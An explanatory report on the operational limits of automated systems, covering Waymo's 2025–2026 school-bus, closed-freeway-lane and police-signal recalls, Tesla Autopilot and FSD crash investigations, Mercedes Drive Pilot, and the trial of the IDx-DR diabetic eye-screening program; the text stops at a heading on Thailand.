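In the week of the November storm, Waymo also stopped using freeways anywhere in the United States, because its cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction. In 2025 and 2026, its cars also mishandled directions from the police and passed school buses that had stopped for children. All three faults arose on roads inside Waymo's operational design domain (ODD), when something had temporarily replaced the usual traffic rules. A school bus can halt traffic in the middle of a block, a row of cones can close a lane, and a police officer can overrule a green light.

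### The school-bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must generally wait until the signals stop. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it then crossed in front of the bus near the children getting off and turned left past the extended stop arm.

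Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes its cars' passing of stopped school buses to a conflict between waiting for the bus and not holding up "priority vehicles", a category that includes school buses. The problem began when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

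The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed corrected software on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

Many of the known passes happened in Austin, where the school district had documented 19, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's defects office to Waymo. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused without explaining why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed its cars now handled school buses better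 than human drivers. The district replied that five more passes had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district described a Waymo driving past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

### Passes after the correction

Some of the five November passes may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that can't explain a pass in Austin on 12 January 2026, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four while the Waymo was waiting.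 Nobody was hurt.

The software did fairly well at first, since it stopped the car and sent a human assistant a sensible question. Answers had come too slowly during the San Francisco blackout, but in Austin the assistant replied in time with a wrong answer, and the car acted on it. The November correction had changed how the software ranked two aims, so it did not address mistakes by human assistants. The NTSB is still investigating this pass and others in Austin, and has not determined a probable cause.

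On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

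The correction may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the query opened almost a year after the correction. If the later incidents were spread over that whole period, they could outnumber the earlier ones even if the weekly number had fallen by 80%. But if nearly all of them happened by mid-March, as the lack of later citations suggests, they were spread over only about 17 weeks, and the weekly number fell by less than half, although the fleet was also growing. The total number of incidents is redacted in the public version of NHTSA's filing, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

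### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. The table lists the entries into closed lanes and construction zones that led to Waymo's two freeway recalls in 2026. The spring figures come from the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn figures come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

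| Date | Entries | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed lanes |

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars and staff handled planned closures. The seven entries in May were different because the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, recalled 3,871 vehicles.

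The June software was better at recognising construction zones and ranked them higher relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car if it detected that the car might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and give more remote assistance to a car that entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The fault returned in early November, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways. About a week later, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide, and on 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

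Press reports disagree about how many vehicles the November recall covers. Rivers gives 4,488 and says that this includes sixth-generation cars. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. That report probably repeats the June figure by mistake. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and was limited to cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

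### Following a police officer

California's freeway ban also followed an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get past a *traffic break* before police blocked the car. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so crews can clear debris or a crash ahead.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California. He still slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because its weaving and flashing lights were reason enough to be careful. Few drivers know a specific rule for this situation, but most can handle it without one.

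On the day it filed the second freeway recall, Waymo also filed one for junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. This recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car may have treated the signal as no longer in force once it lost sight of it, whereas a human driver would normally keep waiting if a lorry passed in front of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

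Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway that it may not use. The second problem is more likely now that Waymo has removed freeways from its service. A restriction that prevents one kind of problem could therefore conflict with a police order.

### Why the next case may be different

Waymo validated its school-bus correction before installing it, and it had good reason to test the June freeway software on the spring cases. But the 13 entries offer little variety, because they happened on only three days, probably at a few sites, with cars running much the same software. If seven cars drive between the same cones, engineers learn a lot about those cones but little about the next closure, which might use barrels, a parked lorry or an arrow board.

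Engineers can estimate the chance that the next failure will have a new cause by using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking. The method divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If a company has recorded 20 failures, 12 from one cause, three from another and one each from five others, the estimate is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%. Even if the company perfectly corrected all seven known causes, about a quarter of the failures would therefore remain, all from new causes.

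This could be what happened with Waymo's closed lanes, though nobody outside the company can tell. The autumn entries may have had new causes, which would call for a wider search, or the June software may have failed to correct the old ones, which would suggest that the testing was poor. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it would be too low for a fleet that is expanding into new cities.

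Waymo's cars have only one job, but they still face competing demands. Both the school-bus recall and the June freeway recall involved rules that were reasonable separately but had the wrong priority. Staying out of a bus's way and steering away from a freeway hazard are usually good driving, but each became dangerous when it outweighed a more important rule. Twenty such rules form 190 pairs, and the right ranking within a pair can change with the situation. Correcting one pair can leave the other 189 untested, or accidentally change some of them if the rules share a component such as the prediction software.

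A broad rule of caution could cover more of the unknown cases than a list of specific rules. For example, a car could stay behind any police vehicle that behaves strangely, or leave a lane whenever several cues suggest that it is closed. The June software follows such a rule when it slows down in a possible construction zone. But a broad rule works only if the car detects that something is odd, and it can cause a lot of disruption when hundreds of cars follow it at once, as happened during the blackout.

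### What the ODD leaves out

None of these events required unusual roads or weather. The Austin pass in January happened on a dry road in clear daylight, with a 35 mph limit. An ODD that lists road types, speeds and weather would include that street whether or not a bus was stopping on it, because those entries describe lasting features of a place or conditions over a wide area. A stop arm is out for perhaps a minute and changes the rules only for drivers near that bus.

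In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied with the operational design domain (ODD), and whether the car in each incident was within its limits. Waymo could formally exclude stopped school buses from the ODD, but the car would still have to respond correctly when it met one, as with roadworks.

Limits on place or time are more useful, because staff can apply them before the car sets out, but they still have to match where the danger occurs. In January, the car passed the bus on a five-lane road, so excluding only the streets around schools might not have prevented it. A ban on driving at school travel times, as Austin had requested, would have prevented it, since the car passed the bus at about 7:55 a.m. But the ban would also have stopped the taxi service during part of the morning rush hour.

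### Removing the freeways

Waymo's freeway pause is the clearest example of shrinking an ODD as a safety measure. Avoiding freeways is much easier than driving correctly through every closure on them, because a car can use its map to plan a route without freeways. If it never drives on a freeway, it can't enter a closed freeway lane, even if its software is no better at recognising one than before.

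Rivers compares the measure with Waymo's interim response to a flood-related recall in May. Floods are harder to exclude because water can cover a street that was open when the trip began, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco on 18 November. A freeway's boundary is fixed, so the freeway restriction should be much more reliable.

Journeys take longer under the restriction, and the cars drive farther on surface streets, where human drivers generally crash more often per mile than on freeways. Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers on those streets, so the added risk is probably small, but it is still a reason to lift the restriction once the cars can handle closures.

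It is hard to know when that point has come. In the spring, Waymo itself decided when to resume. The autumn entries in Rivers' account begin on 1 October, so the cars may have driven on freeways for about three months before the fault reappeared. A period without reported errors is weak evidence that the fault is fixed unless the cars met many closures during it. To be 95% confident that a car mishandles fewer than one closure in 1,000, a company needs its cars to handle about 3,000 varied closures in a row without a mistake.

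The restriction also makes such evidence harder to collect. KQED reports that California's order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo can't build a record on the state's freeways while the order stands. It can use simulation, private tracks and supervised driving in other states, though each may lack features of a real Californian closure. The order will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. The regulator therefore now decides when Waymo can return to freeways in California, while Waymo can still make that decision elsewhere.

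### Acting before a collision

Waymo says neither the school-bus nor the closed-lane incidents caused a collision. According to its school-bus filing, the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. A Waymo that passes a bus illegally may well be less likely to hit a child than a distracted human driver who does the same. Before deciding on the recall, the company compared its cars with human drivers. Human drivers often break this law, and five apparently did so when they passed the Austin bus in January.

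The lack of collisions is reassuring but does not show that the risk was low. Schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 passes between them, according to St-Pierre. If each pass had a 10% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none in 25. Even 100 passes without a collision would be consistent with a risk of 3% per pass, which is far too high when a child may be in the road.

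NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a single media report of an incident that involved no crash. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened. It was also concerned that the car had behaved unexpectedly with pedestrians nearby. In Atlanta, the car had stopped before it drove on. This may be worse than not stopping, because a child can take a stationary car as a sign that it is safe to cross.

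California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had entered active construction zones again after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Road workers rely on a closed lane staying empty, and they may have their backs to the traffic. Waymo's lower crash rate on ordinary streets gives them little protection if its cars do not recognise the closure.

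## Tesla Autopilot and a scope the car did not enforce

When Waymo withdrew its taxis from freeways, it could make every car comply because it plans their routes, whereas people who buy Teslas choose their own. Tesla's owner's manual named the roads that Autopilot, its best-known driver-assistance system, was designed for, but the car let drivers switch it on almost anywhere with adequate lane markings.

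Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they form a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and deal with anything the system misses, which in the crashes described below included lorries crossing the car's path.

### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

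NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, distinguishes two kinds of limit on Autopilot. The software enforced *hard constraints*. For example, the driver had to wear a seat belt, and cruise control held the car to 45 mph if it could not detect the speed limit. *Soft constraints*, including the type of road, were only written instructions. The manual stated that "Autosteer is intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", meaning mainly roads that traffic joins and leaves by slip roads.

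The car already had much of what it needed to enforce its operational design domain (ODD). It used satellite positioning and map data to sort roads into "preferred" and "non-preferred", but this affected only how fast Autopilot could go. On a non-preferred road without a central divider, the driver could set a speed up to 5 mph above the limit. The crash happened on a preferred road, where the driver could set a speed of up to 90 mph even though other traffic could cross the road. A system that enforced its ODD would have used the same kind of data to prevent Autopilot from starting on either road.

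### Three fatal crashes

The NTSB investigated three crashes in which a Tesla driver died with Autopilot on:

| | Williston, May 2016 | Mountain View, March 2018 | Delray Beach, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with crossing traffic | Freeway | Divided highway with crossing traffic |
| Road type within the stated scope? | No | Yes | No |
| Car's speed (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 71 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
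| What the car hit | Lorry turning across its path | Damaged crash cushion at a concrete barrier | Lorry crossing its path |
| Hands detected on the wheel | 25 seconds in 37 minutes | 57% of the last minute | Not in the last 7.7 seconds |

Near Williston, a lorry turned left across the highway and the car drove under its trailer without braking. During the trip, the car had shown the driver seven reminders to hold the wheel. He had responded each time before the warnings reached their final stages, so Autopilot stayed on. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing the Tesla driver to disengage from driving for so long.

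After this crash, Tesla shortened the time before a warning and made Autosteer lock out drivers who ignored too many warnings. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a very similar crash in Delray Beach less than three years later. The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and about two seconds later the car stopped detecting his hands. At that speed, the first reminder was due after about 25 seconds, so the car hit the lorry well before the driver would have received one.

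Better-timed reminders would have had little chance to help in Delray Beach. If Autosteer had refused to start, the driver would have had to steer, which would probably have kept his eyes on the road. He would still have needed to react fairly quickly, because the lorry pulled out less than about four seconds before the impact, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen it in time to act.

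Restricting Autopilot by road type would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, because the car was on a freeway, where a map check would have allowed the system to run. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the lane markings were faded, and Autopilot steered the car into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit. With no vehicle ahead, the car then accelerated towards the barrier. The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. Preventing the crash would have required an attentive driver or better software.

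The Nation's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered the driver towards the same area days before the crash, and that he had corrected it in time. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times. A consistent error is easier to anticipate than a random one, but that only helps if the driver is looking when it recurs.

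### Should the driver decide where to use it?

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards limiting their Level 2 systems to the conditions those systems were designed for. The agency can't order such changes. The other five carmakers described what they were doing in response, but Tesla had not officially responded when the NTSB finished its Mountain View report in 2020.

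Tesla said during that investigation that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It considered Autopilot safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

There is some logic to this. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to look out for crossing lorries on every road, so using Autopilot on a road with junctions does not change who is responsible for noticing them. An attentive driver might also benefit from help with steering on an ordinary highway. But the argument assumes that drivers are attentive, and in these crashes they were not. It is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's manual, which tells drivers where to use Autosteer and so implies that not every road is acceptable. The NTSB concluded that by relying on drivers to be always attentive and well informed,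 Tesla had created a system "designed to fail".

The NTSB also asked NHTSA, which can force a recall, to check that carmakers had such safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a method for checking and would act if it found a pattern of defects. This avoids imposing rules on a technology that is still changing, but it means waiting for crashes. The NTSB thought NHTSA might have prevented the Delray Beach crash if it had acted after Williston.

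### Why drivers stop watching

The automation complacency that contributed to Uber's crash in Tempe also affects people who use Level 2 systems in their own cars. The NTSB, citing research going back to 1993, explains that users of a system that behaves consistently and reliably for long periods may not respond properly when they need to intervene. The consistency that makers present as a safety feature can therefore make drivers less ready to intervene, which Level 2 systems rely on them to do.

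A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver fails to catch 1% of them, so one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the system 100 times as reliable, so it makes a mistake only every 100,000 miles. But because the driver now almost never has to intervene, he misses half the mistakes. One goes uncorrected every 200,000 miles, so the danger has only halved. If the driver stopped watching, the rate would return to one every 100,000 miles, the same as before the improvement.

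Drivers may also come to trust a system too much after a run of uneventful trips. The man who died in Delray Beach had owned his Tesla for about three months and took the same highway to work every day. On each uneventful commute with Autopilot, he would have seen that it could hold a lane there, but not how it would respond to a lorry pulling out. A driver can easily confuse these two abilities because the road looks the same in both cases. His wife had found him vigilant when she rode with him, so his attention may have varied from trip to trip.

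A study that IIHS published with MIT researchers in 2024 followed 14 people who were new to Autopilot as they each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The drivers usually responded within seconds, and fewer warnings escalated as the drivers learned the pattern. The warnings changed behaviour, but a driver can learn to nudge the wheel on time without watching the road any more closely. Fourteen participants are too few to reliably estimate how often such habits lead to crashes.

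Autopilot's driver monitoring was weak partly because it inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel, which are a poor indicator of where a driver is looking. Some other manufacturers use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. The NTSB cites a 2015 NHTSA study in which prompting drivers after two seconds of disengagement kept them more attentive than waiting seven seconds. Warnings that combined sound or vibration with a visual signal also worked better than warnings that used only one kind of signal.

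### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts 467 of them into three categories:

- **Front of the car (211):** The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
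- **Loss of grip (145):** The car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on a wet surface.
- **Accidental override (111):** The driver's movement of the wheel switched off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on, and the car left the road.

NHTSA set aside the other 489 crashes for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. Of these, 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system.

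The strongest evidence of inattention comes from the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. A car at 70 mph covers more than 150 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators examined drivers' responses, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, which is good evidence that the requirements were too weak.

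Some drivers also switched Autosteer off by accident. Autosteer resisted the driver's attempts to steer and switched off if the driver pushed hard enough, while the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. A driver could therefore make a slight correction without realising that Autosteer was no longer steering. NHTSA analysed 55 crashes that followed such overrides in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override.

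NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use freely. It also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. However, the investigation does not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because it covers crashes and not the times when a driver noticed a hazard and braked in time. The total number of Autopilot crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla learns mainly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

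### The recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, covering every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its software update made the warnings more effective and showed more clearly which features were on. The update did not confine Autosteer to limited-access roads, so drivers could still use it on a highway like the one in Delray Beach.

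On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Quartz reports that the agency was concerned about crashes involving updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The drivers who most need such a safeguard are the least likely to use it, because a driver who dislikes being told to watch the road can leave it off. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

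Tesla has since stopped selling Autopilot in its largest market. In January 2026, it stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, but kept cruise control. Buyers who want automatic steering have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving. Many older cars still have Autopilot.

Fatal crashes have continued, but the public records of them are heavily redacted and give little detail. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three American cases found in federal filings that November. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left an interstate in Missouri. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a car that crossed a central reservation and killed a man. The fact that a system was on does not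 establish that it caused the crash, and without more detail, outsiders can't judge whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

### Full Self-Driving in fog and glare

Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) is also a Level 2 system. It follows a route through city streets, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, so its scope is much wider than Autopilot's. This makes a driver less likely to use it on the wrong type of road, but there are many more situations the software could mishandle.

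NHTSA opened an investigation into some of these in October 2025. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that it covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or changing into a lane for oncoming traffic. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency also began examining a crash into a house that killed a resident. The driver had told police that a driver-assistance system was on.

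Another investigation concerns FSD's use in poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the problem or alert the driver until just before impact. In March 2026, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles.

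This kind of limit is much harder to enforce than a restriction to certain roads. A car can look up the road type on a map before Autosteer starts, but it has to detect glare while driving, using the same cameras that the glare impairs. Tesla began to improve the detection software in June 2024, and its own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Radar can provide a separate check in fog, but Tesla began to drop it in 2021. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for material about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

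Nine crashes among millions of cars could still be a low rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with each system on, which would help to establish the rate, although Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of gaps in its records. The agency's more basic concern is that the drivers may not have realised that FSD had exceeded its abilities or that they needed to intervene. Drivers can't be expected to take over when the system reaches its limits if neither the road nor the car makes those limits obvious.

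### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Mercedes chose a much narrower scope for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that went on sale in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. The American version worked only on certain mapped freeways, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and clear weather, and in heavy traffic with a vehicle to follow. The software checked these conditions and would not start if one was missing. It would not have started near Williston or in Delray Beach, where both the road and the speed were outside its limits.

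Within these limits, the driver could look away from the road and watch a film. If the conditions changed, Drive Pilot asked the driver to take over and allowed up to ten seconds to respond. If the driver did not respond, it braked to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. This design relies on the car, rather than the driver, to detect early enough that the system can no longer handle the conditions. A driver who has been watching a film may still take over badly.

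Drive Pilot's safety record is largely unknown. Few people bought the system, and Mercedes does not appear to have published mileage and crash figures that would allow a comparison with human drivers. Low speeds and the absence of crossing traffic should make severe crashes rare, but human drivers also have few severe crashes in motorway queues for the same reason.

The restrictions also made Drive Pilot hard to sell, since many owners could use it only in traffic jams. Mercedes raised the limit in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h in 2025, then left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class launched in January 2026. Journalists attributed the decision to weak demand and high costs. Mercedes has said it intends to return to Level 3 with a more capable system, but Drive Pilot does not appear to be back on sale. Meanwhile, the company is promoting a Level 2 system that works on city streets and, like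 Tesla's, needs the driver to keep watching.

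## An eye test that looks for one disease

Drive Pilot checked the road, the speed and the weather before it would start. IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, can also be used only under a short list of conditions, but it checks only the photographs itself, and the clinic has to check the rest. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the program as LumineticsCore. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

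The disease is diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but people often notice nothing in the early stages, when treatment works best. Doctors therefore advise people with diabetes to have their eyes examined every year.

### One camera and three possible results

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces, sets out the scope:

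- Patients: adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy
- Camera: the Topcon NW400 and no other
- Images: two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and one on the macula (the area of sharpest vision)
- Operators: clinic staff, who need training but no experience of photographing eyes
- Results: "more than mild" retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality

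"More than mild" means level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling of the macula. A specialist should examine patients who meet either criterion. American guidelines recommend another check in a year for the rest.

The FDA's announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, also rules out pregnant patients. People with blurred vision or other symptoms should go straight to an eye doctor. Clinic staff have to ask about pregnancy and symptoms.

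A separate quality algorithm decides whether the program gives a diagnosis at all. In the trial that led to the authorisation, abstention worked as follows:

1. The operator submitted four photographs, and the algorithm checked within seconds that they showed the right parts of the retina with adequate focus, colour and exposure.
2. If they were inadequate, it reported whether the problem was the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tried again.
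3. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could make three more.
4. If these failed too, the result was "insufficient quality".

If a patient gets no result in ordinary use, the FDA's instructions tell the clinic to retest them immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. The instructions warn that a patient whose photographs are still unreadable after eye drops may have a cataract or retinopathy that threatens their sight.

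When the photographs pass, the diagnostic algorithm looks for particular kinds of damage, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A final step combines these findings into a single answer for the patient.

### The 2017 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the program on 900 people at ten American primary care clinics. Existing clinic staff operated it after four hours' training. At the same visit, a specialist photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers then graded the pictures without knowing the program's answer. IDx, the company Abràmoff led, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

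Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 40 had no usable expert grading and 33 got no diagnosis from the program. The other 819 divide as follows:

| Expert grading | Program: detected | Program: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 ÷ 198 = 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 556 ÷ 621 = 89.5%. To find enough cases, the researchers had recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Adjusting for this gives the figures people usually quote, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

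Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%.

Most of the missed cases were moderate. The program detected 37 of the 38 people whose expert photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy. It detected 16 of the 19 people whose thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. It probably did less well on these cases because a flat photograph shows thickness poorly. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors who examined patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading standard. Those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the program's 87% is good.

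The share of cases found also depends on what a clinic does with people who get no diagnosis. The program gave no diagnosis to 33 of the 852 people with an expert grading (3.9%), and ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. If the clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, it finds those ten, for a total of 183 of 208 cases, or 88%. If it sends them home, it finds 173, or 83%.

Even for a program with a single task, measured accuracy also depends on how doctors separate mild from serious disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) describes a Dutch study that compared the program with specialists using two grading schemes. On the same patients, the program's sensitivity was 91% under one scheme and 68% under the other.

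### Ten sets of photographs of the same eyes

The FDA also wanted to know whether the program's answer changed with the operator or the camera. IDx invited back 24 trial participants, half of them with more than mild retinopathy. Three operators using two cameras put each person through the full procedure ten times. The program could read 235 of the 240 sets of photographs. Its answers never varied for 23 people, and it gave a different answer once for the remaining person.

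In its summary, the FDA calls this a test of repeatability and reproducibility. Because the operators took new photographs each time, it mainly measured stability, in the sense used in earlier sections. The result is very good, but a group this small may have included few borderline cases, where answers are most likely to change.

A program that nearly always gives the same answer for the same eyes will miss most of the same people if it tests them again. If it instead missed 13% of cases at random, a second test the next day would reduce the misses to 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%. The FDA counts on later screening to catch missed cases, since retinopathy usually progresses slowly. That is reasonable for a test a year later, mainly because the disease may be easier to detect by then, but repeating the test immediately would help much less.

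### What happens to 1,000 patients

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how common the disease is. The table applies the trial's adjusted sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients at two levels of prevalence, assuming that 4% of patients get no result, whether or not they have the disease.

| | 20% have the disease | 4% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected | 167 | 33 |
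| Missed | 25 | 5 |
| False alarms | 71 | 86 |
| Correctly cleared | 697 | 836 |
| No result | 40 | 40 |
| Share of "detected" results that are correct | 70% | 28% |

The first column is close to the trial participants whom the researchers had not selected for high blood sugar, 19% of whom had more than mild retinopathy. The second resembles a group of primary care patients in the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*. The program flagged 138 of the 965 people with readable photographs, and 27.5% of those results were correct, almost exactly as the table predicts. It missed nobody with the disease, but only 38 people had it, so the result is still compatible with a true sensitivity of 91%.

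Nearly three-quarters of the test's alarms are false, but a false alarm usually leads only to an eye appointment that guidelines recommend every year anyway. A missed case can mean a year without treatment. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms, provided there are enough specialists to see everyone the program flags.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

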